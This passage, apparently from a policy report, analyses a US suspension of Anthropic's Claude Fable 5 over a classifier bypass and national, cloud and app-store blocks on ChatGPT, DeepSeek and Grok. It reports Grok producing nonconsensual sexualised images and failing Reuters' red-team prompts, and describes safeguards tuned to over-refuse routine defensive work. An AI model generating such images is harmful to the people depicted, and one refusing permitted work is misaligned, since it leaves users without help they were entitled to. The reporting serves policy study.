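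Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is a useful second opinion because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the suspension, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The description also appears to cover the safeguards in place on 12 June. If CAISI thought those were already extraordinarily strong, its assessment supports the repaired model but also weakens the case for having suspended it.

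Officials identified the fault, Anthropic chose and built the remedy, and government researchers tested it, much as in a clinical hold on a drug trial. The officials' influence over the model itself was limited to the behaviour they had named. No public account suggests that they demanded changes to the weights.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

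The company says it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests a safety margin. A bypass that reaches only the margin makes the model do something it was supposed to refuse, but the task may be routine work for people who defend software. According to the company, Amazon's researchers got into the margin but no further.

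Security experts mostly agreed. In an open letter, summarised in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they argued that models of this class are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories, who worked at Nvidia, Adobe, Google and other companies, thought the greater danger was depriving defenders of good tools while attackers kept theirs. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with Amazon's report. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, so she was not fully independent, but there were many signatories, and several worked for Anthropic's competitors.

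In his letter, Lutnick cited the larger risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none had abilities beyond Mythos's level. Sacks said that the partner who reported the bypass considered it serious. He found it odd for Anthropic to play down a weakness in a model whose hacking abilities it had advertised as dangerous. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The evidence for that suspicion is unknown, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company.

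The best argument for the government is that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given Mythos 5's abilities to anyone with an account. Uren cites a colleague who noted that Anthropic's whole release strategy relied on the safeguards working. Researchers had found a way past some of them within three days of the launch. Officials might reasonably have taken that as a warning about the rest, even if the first results were trivial.

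The safeguards were deliberately set to block more than the most dangerous requests, so a small gap in that margin is only a weak warning that they would fail against those requests. Testers had spent thousands of hours before release looking for a universal jailbreak and had not found one. The published evidence strongly favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, and the government has released nothing to contradict it.

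The new classifier has little safety value on either view. If Anthropic and the security experts are right, it blocks work that many other models will do, and a blocked request may go to one of those models, Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If the officials are right that the whole set of safeguards might be unreliable, blocking one technique leaves most of the danger in place.

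The classifier may also do some harm. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reports that Moussouris wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders. Her first claim looks too strong, because the classifier blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique. Her second fits Anthropic's admission about false alarms. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also predicts that the change will make defensive work with Fable 5 harder. Some professionals were already complaining that the model refused too much.

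### What Anthropic promised

The commitments cover much more than the repair. Frenkel and Swanson list three in their New York Times report on the 30 June letter, one of which applies to future models as well as the two suspended ones. Anthropic's announcement gives more detail, most of which fits under one of Lutnick's headings.

| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Related promises in Anthropic's announcement |
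|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly; monitor the main channels for reporting them around the clock; let the government test new safeguards |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | Give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards; assign staff to help with the tests; work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard |
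| Tell the government about malicious activity | Report significant patterns of misuse; share threat reports before publishing them; join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |

Anthropic also promised teams for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing, without saying how much.

Early access could matter more than the classifier. Officials who test a model before release can find faults without relying on Amazon to report them, and can ask for a repair before the model has users. But Anthropic promised access before a broad release, so a model it keeps for its own use may not be covered. Anthropic would also apparently decide whether a new model advances the relevant abilities enough to qualify.

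Not all of Anthropic's commitments were concessions. The company had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had long wanted common rules for all developers, so it probably gave up little by promising to work towards an industry standard. The shutdown may have secured the extra access, staff and computing power, or it may only have hastened an agreement that was already coming. An executive order had set up a voluntary system of early access on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown.

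In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the need for a licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by lawyers who advise government contractors, points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the control and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are also secret.

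The second part of the clause supports the commitments, because Anthropic knows what it could lose by breaking them. The first part weakens them, because officials can reimpose the control if circumstances change, even if Anthropic has done everything it promised. Nobody has defined a change of circumstances, so a new jailbreak, a more capable model, or a new official with a different view of Anthropic might count.

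### What changed after the halt began

The shutdown order gave Anthropic a reason to make the repair that the threat alone had not. Before the shutdown, refusing carried an uncertain risk. Once the shutdown began, the company was losing revenue, and Sacks had said publicly that a patch would end it. Officials had also begun explaining their concerns in person, so engineers had something specific to work on.

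Judging by its later statements, Anthropic probably would not have added the classifier without the halt. In the guidance it published after the model returned, the low-risk category includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of requests of this kind as part of its safety margin, but it expects to allow many and would like the margin to be smaller. The halt seems to have made the model stricter than Anthropic would have chosen on technical grounds.

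The same guidance includes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Raters consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. The bypass that led to an 18-day shutdown would apparently score 0, based on Anthropic's own test results.

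Anthropic is drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes governments will use it too. A shared scale would help officials decide which reports need urgent action. It would also let developers influence the standards officials use to judge them. If the Commerce Department adopted the current draft, another halt over a bypass like Amazon's would be much harder to justify. The 30 June letter, as reported, does not require the department to adopt the draft.

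Other developers have also had to reconsider how likely a halt is. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Later that summer, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request. The government could probably get more with its next threat than it got from Anthropic on the morning of 12 June. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

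### Whether Anthropic kept its commitments

Lutnick appears satisfied. When an interviewer asked on 1 September whether he trusted Amodei, he said that the government trusted Anthropic and that "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The next day he introduced Brown to a room of G20 ministers. Axios credits Brown with repairing the relationship through several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross.

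Lutnick's statement is good evidence that he saw no reason to bring back the control, but weaker evidence that Anthropic kept each promise. He was speaking in general terms about a company whose relations with the administration had improved, and outsiders have never seen the terms, so they cannot compare its conduct with them. They can confirm that Anthropic kept a few of the smaller promises by publishing the draft scale and opening a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. The public does not know whether officials received early access to each new model or how much computing power they got.

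Anthropic has continued to release models. Opus 5 came out in July, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists two successors to Fable 5. The company also changed Fable 5's biology safeguards, which reduced false alarms substantially, and the government did not publicly object. The clause has therefore not stopped Anthropic from adjusting safeguards that officials had not complained about.

Anthropic took a different approach with Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the company did not train the model on cybersecurity, so its classifiers could trigger 85 percent less often than Fable's. Mowshowitz expects this to help only for a short time, since the model's abilities in such areas were still much closer to Mythos 5's than to Opus 4.8's. He also mentions the hope that a less threatening model would keep the government calmer. If that hope influenced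 the design, the June order affected a model it never covered. But Anthropic had other reasons to want fewer false alarms, and has been trying to reduce them since Fable 5's launch.

No renewed threat to impose the control seems to have become public since July. That is consistent with Lutnick's praise, but also with officials making private requests that Anthropic quietly accepted. The first demand became public largely because Anthropic refused it. The government has less need to repeat the threat openly now that its reserved right is in writing and one shutdown has already happened.

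## National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The US government could take Claude Fable 5 away from users everywhere because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments can only block a foreign developer in their own market, and the developer keeps its customers elsewhere. Italy, South Korea, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked chatbots in this way between 2023 and 2026. In most cases the developer changed something within weeks, but there is no sign that any of them retrained a model.

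### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. On 31 March it announced a temporary ban on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data. The order did not ban the chatbot itself, but ChatGPT can hardly answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy.

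The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out what OpenAI had to do and by when:

- by 30 April, publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to Italians before they sign up
- by 30 April, ask Italian users their age and turn away those under 18
- by 30 April, stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely instead on their consent or on "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that doesn't require consent
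- by 30 April, let people object to this use of their data, and let them have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible
- by 15 May, run a publicity campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet
- by 31 May, submit a plan for a system that would verify ages by the end of September

The authority said it would lift the ban if OpenAI met the April conditions, so OpenAI knew what would end the block. Anthropic says it had no such information on the morning of its own shutdown.

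ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had published a page explaining to users and non-users what personal data it trains on. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) lists this among several improvements from the Garante's announcement. OpenAI also gave people across Europe a right to object, as iubenda's *OpenAI to lift ban on ChatGPT in Italy* notes, so Italy's block changed the service in other European countries too.

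Only the demand about false statements might have required changing the model itself. A language model has no separate, editable record for each person, so correcting what it says about someone could mean retraining it. The Garante had allowed for erasure where correction was impossible. OpenAI offered erasure and said that it could not yet correct inaccuracies. The Garante had written all the demands, but for the hardest one it depended on OpenAI to say what was feasible.

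The inquiry continued after the block ended, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaking privacy law. OpenAI said it would appeal, and complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. If so, OpenAI had made its changes to get back into a market where its revenue for that period was less than €1 million.

### DeepSeek's two answers

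A chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular around the world in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date.

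In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated. It appointed a local representative, and its apps disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on 15 February. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as a pause by the company while it worked with the authorities. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes that the pause stopped new downloads but let existing users keep using the app, and that DeepSeek's website stayed open.

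On 24 April South Korea's data-protection commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' information and prompts to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek resumed downloads within days, after rewriting its privacy policy and issuing a Korean version. It had also let users opt out of having their data sent to those two countries, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations.

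Italy and South Korea each have between 50 and 60 million people, so market size does not obviously explain the difference. A likelier reason is that to satisfy the Garante, DeepSeek would have had to accept that European law applied to it, which would have invited demands from privacy regulators across the European Union. The changes it made for South Korea had no such consequence. This is a guess, since DeepSeek has not explained its reasoning, but it fits the evidence that targets resist when they expect one concession to lead to others.

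Neither block could do much to stop people from running DeepSeek's models, because the company had published the weights of its main ones. But the regulators were worried about where people's data went, and a copy running on a Korean company's own computers does not have to send any data to DeepSeek.

### Three blocks on Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available in its own app, on a website and on Musk's social network X, where its account replies to public posts. In late 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the account for 24 hours and found that it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85 percent of all the images it generated. Some such images showed children.

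Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January 2026, requiring effective technical safeguards. *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026) reports that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator rejected these replies because the risk came from the tool's design. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (Bloomberg, 2026) notes that people could still make images for free in the separate app.

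Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, the first country to do so. Its officials had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards to stop people from making pornography from photos of Indonesian residents. Malaysia restricted Grok on 11 January and said the restriction would last until effective safeguards were in place. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the limit covered all users on X. The Philippines blocked Grok anyway, on 16 January.

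The three governments' threats were easy to believe because they had little to lose and were used to blocking online content. People had other chatbots, and Malaysia's order did not block the rest of X. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked more than 2.7 million items of online content in 2025, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, argues that this kind of experience gave all three countries the legal and practical means to act quickly.

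But their blocks could remove only part of the harm, because somebody in another country could still make a sexualised image of an Indonesian woman and post it on X, where Indonesians would see it. Trajano also warns that bans by single countries may lead users to find ways around them.

### What X promised

The Philippines was the first country to restore access to Grok, on 21 January, after five days. According to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the country's cybercrime agency said that xAI had contacted it and stated that the platform "will no longer use any content manipulation". xAI also promised to exclude pornography. Taken literally, the pledge on content manipulation was a much broader concession than X's worldwide limit on revealing clothing, since it would rule out harmless editing too. The Sun Daily's *Philippines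 lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) reports that the concession applied only to the local market.

It is unclear how thoroughly the Philippine agencies checked xAI's fixes. An official said they had looked at the company's safeguards. But the Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) places the government's technical assessment before the ban, while Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) places it before Grok's return. An assessment made before the ban would have covered the original problem but not the fixes.

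Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X "has confirmed" it had implemented the required measures. The regulator did not say what the measures were, so the public has only its word and X's that they are in place. It may well have received better answers in private, since it had asked for technical safeguards and rejected X's first answers less than three weeks earlier.

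Indonesia waited longest to restore access to Grok. On 26 January its communications minister told a parliamentary committee that Grok would remain blocked until the government was certain it complied. On 1 February, after three weeks, the government announced a conditional return based on a letter from X. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the letter covered stronger technical safeguards, restricted access to certain features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called it "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said the ministry would not hesitate to ban Grok again if it found violations. Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision* reports that officials planned to test X's measures only after Grok was back.

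This order of events makes some sense because the ministry could block Grok again within a day, so it risked less by trusting X than the US aviation authority would have by trusting Boeing. But X's promises, at least as the ministry summarised them, contain nothing a tester could measure. Almost any new filter would count as a stronger technical safeguard. The Garante's list was much more precise, although a privacy notice is also much easier to specify than a safe image generator.

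### Tests of the new limits

Reuters ran the most informative test, reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine of its reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the full counts.

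| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 failures, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent, and Grok still produced the images.

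Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second batch reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so Grok may have improved, but this is far from certain. Across both batches, Grok failed to produce a sexualised image 24 times, but its response described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, showed a different person or returned a generic error, which is poor evidence of a safeguard.

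The first batch began on the day X announced its new limits, so some prompts may have come before the limits fully took effect. The second batch came two weeks later, after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access. However, the reporters were in the United States and the United Kingdom, and X had said it would apply further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, so Grok may have produced fewer of them in Manila or Kuala Lumpur. None of the three governments that blocked Grok appears to have published a count that would show whether it did.

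X's measures reduced the number of sexualised images on Grok's public X account, where the scandal had been most visible, Reuters found. But the chatbot still made them when reporters asked. The measures therefore do little to help people whose colleagues share such images at work.

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. Developers therefore knew how to prevent this fault, at least for prompts as blunt as these. xAI could probably have done much more, and the governments could have asked it to match its competitors' refusal rate.

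Later evidence is less exact. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED reviewed material on Grok's website and found sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including a member of the US Congress. It also found fewer images that "undressed" real people than in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) explains that users had learned to get around the limits with veiled descriptions. A review of what a site hosts cannot give a failure rate, because it does not count the requests that Grok refused, but it shows that the limits still let some deepfakes through five months after X announced them. Canada's privacy commissioner said at about the same time that he had seen no evidence yet that the limits worked.

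None of the three governments seems to have blocked Grok again in response. They may have tested the local version and been satisfied, or lost interest once the images stopped appearing in public.

### Blocks and other pressure

Regulators in much larger markets were also pursuing X during the same weeks. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission ordered X to keep documents about Grok, then opened an investigation on 26 January. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Campaigners were also pressing app stores to act.

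xAI's first limit, which applied to non-subscribers, came a day before any country had blocked Grok, so a block cannot have caused it. The worldwide limit of 14 January came before the Philippine block, so that block cannot have caused it either. It came a few days after the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, but also two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Social Media Today attributes xAI's changes to the threat of regional bans on both X and Grok. That may be right, but losing X in Britain would have hurt Musk's companies more than losing Grok in Malaysia.

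The blocks are a better explanation for the local promises. xAI offered to end image manipulation in the Philippines five days after losing access there, and X wrote its letter to Indonesia's minister while Grok was still offline. No European or American authority had asked for the offer or the letter. Outsiders know less about these promises than about any other part of X's response.

In Britain, an Ofcom investigation led X to fix a flaw without a block. Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March 2026 using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). During the wider investigation, it found that accounts with no proof of age could open pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The flaw was unrelated to the reports about Grok and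 was probably easy to fix. But Ofcom had found it independently and could describe it precisely, which Indonesia's ministry did not publicly do with any flaw in Grok.

The investigations into Grok have been slow. Ofcom concluded in February that Grok's developer, xAI, was outside its jurisdiction, and by mid-October it had not issued even a provisional finding against X. The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. That day, Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X should have covered Grok in the annual risk reports it files under European law. None of its three reports covered Grok. A ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the European Union the same week. The Asian governments got written commitments in days or weeks, though perhaps partly because X already had reason to fear slower and more powerful regulators.

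Two US state attorneys general also sued Musk's companies over Grok in November 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had already told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok. Any later improvement in Grok could be due more to these legal costs than to the three short blocks in January.

### What goes with compliance

The table compares the six blocks. The three on Grok concern one developer and one fault, so they are not independent of each other.

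| Block | Fault alleged | Demand | Length | What the developer changed or promised | Who checked | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | Data breach; poor information about use of personal data | Dated list of notices, rights and age checks | 4 weeks | Notices and a right to object | The Garante | Fine of €15 million in 2024 |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | Inadequate answers about Italians' data | Stop processing the data | No end date | Conceded nothing; denied that European law applied | No fix to check | Published models still available from others |
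| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | Sending data abroad without consent | Lawful grounds for transfers, among other recommendations | 10 weeks, new downloads only | New privacy policy; opt-out from transfers | Data-protection commission | App returned with some recommendations not accepted |
| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | Sexualised images of real people | Proof of compliance with national rules | 3 weeks | Worldwide limits on X; letter promising more safeguards | Ministry, after the return | Ministry kept the right to block again |
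| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Same | Effective technical safeguards | 12 days | Worldwide limits on X; other measures not made public | Regulator, relying on X's confirmation | Continued monitoring |
| Philippines, Grok (2026) | Same | Safeguards and compliance with national law | 5 days | Promise to end image manipulation locally | Officials say they checked safeguards | Continued monitoring |

No developer is known to have changed a model's weights because of any of these blocks. OpenAI and DeepSeek mainly changed what they told users and what users could refuse. xAI changed who could make images and where, and which requests the Grok account would carry out. The last change affects what the system produces, but a filter around the model could achieve it. xAI did not answer Reuters' questions about changes to its algorithm.

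Market size does not reliably predict which developers complied. OpenAI made changes across Europe in response to Italy, where it earned very little, and DeepSeek responded in opposite ways to two countries of similar size. A developer may care more about the customers it expects in a few years, or about what other governments will do, than about the revenue it loses during a block. Both were good reasons for OpenAI to settle in 2023, since other European authorities could have copied Italy's order.

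The effect of several countries acting together is harder to judge, because the three that blocked Grok did not really coordinate. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted within a week of each other but made separate demands and settled separately, which allowed X to give each government its own assurances. The Philippines restored access while the other two were still blocking Grok. If the three had agreed on one test and all kept Grok offline until it passed, X would have found it harder to satisfy them with a letter. Trajano recommends common standards across Southeast Asia partly because companies otherwise face different rules in each country and the weakest safeguards leave people unprotected.

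All six blocks were public, so it is impossible to tell from them whether a private demand would have worked better. Publicity did influence what got fixed. X acted most effectively on Grok's public replies, which anyone could see and count. After WIRED asked about the deepfakes it had found, some disappeared. Journalists can get particular images removed this way, but a developer that responds only to what they find has little reason to fix the rest.

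The burden of complying best fits the outcomes. A privacy notice, an opt-out and an age question are easy to add, and the companies that made such changes did so quickly. DeepSeek's refusal in Italy also fits if the burden includes wider exposure to European law. xAI faced a more burdensome demand because it had promoted Grok's permissiveness, including a "spicy" mode for making videos. It restricted the most conspicuous use but left much of the ability in place.

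Indonesia also obtained compliance without blocking anyone. By December 2025 its communications ministry had sent 61 warning letters to online services that had not registered with the government. Most of them, including OpenAI, then registered, a step that requires no change to an AI model.

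## Threats by cloud hosts, app stores and payment firms

In January 2026, while three Asian governments were blocking Grok, Apple was privately threatening to remove it from its App Store. A private firm can stop carrying an AI model without a new law or an official order, as long as its contract allows it. The big cloud companies' standard contracts give them wide freedom to do so.

### What hosting contracts allow

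Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers that many AI models run on. The AWS (2026) customer agreement, last updated in June, lets AWS suspend some or all of a customer's service as soon as it gives notice. To do so, AWS must reasonably determine that the customer, or someone using the customer's product, poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could expose AWS to legal liability, or has seriously breached the agreement. A jailbreak that helped people attack others' software would arguably be a security risk.

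A suspension of this kind can work as a conditional halt. AWS may end the contract immediately if the customer has not fixed the problem within 30 days. AWS's separate service terms also let it ask the customer to remove or disable access to material that breaks the law or AWS's rules. If the customer has not done so within two business days, AWS may do it itself or suspend the service.

Google described a similar procedure in 2024. It warns cloud customers who break its rules and may suspend those who do not respond in time. In a security emergency, it may suspend a customer without warning. Customers who have fixed the problem can appeal, and Google's staff answer within two business days. Google's acceptable-use policy also makes customers responsible for what their own users do.

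These procedures require the customer to end a violation but mostly let the customer choose how. An AI developer might retrain its model, add a filter or close the accounts of the people who misused it. AWS requires customers to suspend a user as soon as they learn of that user's violation, so the obvious first response is to close accounts, which doesn't change the model.

AWS risks little legally by suspending a customer. Its agreement excludes liability for lost profits and generally caps damages at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. AWS can also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. A customer that has paid its bills then has another 30 days to retrieve its files, but AWS doesn't promise this when it ends a contract because of a violation. A small developer that kept its only copy of the weights on AWS could lose the ability to correct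 its model.

The leading developers negotiate their own contracts, and the suspension terms are mostly secret. These developers probably have better protection, since a company that commits to spending $100 billion with a host is unlikely to accept being dropped on 30 days' notice.

### Musk's claimed right to take computers back

One host has publicly tied its supply of computers to an AI developer's conduct. In May 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre with about 220,000 specialised chips. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk then claimed the right, in a post on X, to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models harmed humanity. The companies' announcement did not mention this right, and it is unclear whether the contract includes it.

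Anthropic and SpaceX have since described the deal in investor filings. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the filings, quotes no term about the conduct of Anthropic's models. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under two agreements that run into 2029. Either company can cancel an agreement by giving 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore leave either agreement in early April 2027 at the soonest, unless another clause lets it act faster.

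Three months' notice would be too slow to stop a model that was already harming people, and it would give Anthropic time to look for other computers. A conduct clause would add something only if it let SpaceX withdraw much sooner. Musk has also not said what Anthropic would have to change to get the computers back, so the threat cannot get Anthropic to make any particular change to a model. The threat could make Anthropic more cautious in general, or just more anxious to stay on good terms with Musk.

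Whether SpaceX would carry out such a threat depends on how easily it could replace Anthropic. In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because advanced AI chips were scarce, or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to make replacement sound easy, because it was arguing that it did not depend on the contracts and so need not publish them. Anthropic's monthly payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion, two and a half times the June figure. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

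SpaceX also has reasons unrelated to safety for taking the computers back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that a short lease lets SpaceX reclaim the capacity if it needs more for training Grok. Musk says SpaceX asked for the short term. If SpaceX gave notice after a safety dispute, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was worried about Claude or wanted the chips for a competing model.

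### The host that left Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models and use them to make pictures. In December 2023 its generator depended on OctoML, a company that generated images from users' prompts on AWS servers. On 5 December the technology news site 404 Media reported that people were using the service to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and images that OctoML's staff thought "could be categorized as child pornography".

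Civitai added two safeguards that day, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The first blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It worked for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus when 404 Media tried it, but the generator still made sexual images of others. The second was an embedding, a small add-on that changes what a model tends to produce. Civitai applied it automatically to sexual prompts to steer the model away from depicting children.

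Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML at first indicated it would keep Civitai as a customer. OctoML added its own filter that blocked all sexually explicit images, but ended the relationship a few days after the investigation appeared. By then, Civitai was telling users that it had found a possible replacement and that explicit images might return the next day.

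OctoML had more control than an ordinary cloud host because it handled each prompt and image. It could make a shallow correction without Civitai's agreement and without changing any model's weights. OctoML gave up that control when it left, so its filter no longer applied to Civitai's users. Civitai was looking for a host that would handle what OctoML had refused.

No public evidence suggests that OctoML offered to keep hosting Civitai in return for particular changes. Civitai's safeguards appeared on the day the article was published, so bad publicity explains them better than a threat from its host. A developer in Civitai's position could conclude that fixing a problem does little to stop a nervous supplier from leaving.

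Civitai tightened its rules on explicit images in April 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor still stopped handling its payments in May. Civitai kept allowing much legal adult material and offered customers other ways to pay. It banned content depicting real people in May, but it gave new laws as a reason, so the ban is not clear evidence that losing card payments changed its policy.

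The processor could apply this pressure without understanding image generators, because it only had to decide which customers were too risky to serve. But a company that only wants to avoid risk may prefer to drop a customer, particularly a small one, rather than spend months checking a fix. In the compliance inequality set out earlier, that raises the chance of a halt even after a fix, and so lowers what the developer will spend on fixing the problem.

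### Fixes for the App Store

Apple reviews apps before listing them, so it can demand changes and check the new version. Its dispute with Parler, a social network popular with the American right, shows how a company can comply for Apple's customers alone. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating violent posts, judged the answer inadequate and removed the app. AWS also stopped hosting Parler, which took the whole network offline for about a month.

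Parler returned to the App Store that May with a stricter iPhone app, which hid posts that Parler's moderation system had labelled as hate. Apple had got Parler to change what the app showed, but Parler still published many of the hidden posts on its website, behind a warning.

Grok came under similar pressure in January 2026 over its sexualised images. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden, three senators urged Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X from their app stores. They argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores were safer than direct downloads. Apple uses the same claims to defend its control over what iPhone owners can install, so the letter gave it a reason to act that was unrelated to its revenue from Grok.

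According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, which draws on NBC News' report of Apple's 30 January letter to the senators, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then decided that X had largely solved its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. After more discussion, it approved another version as substantially improved.

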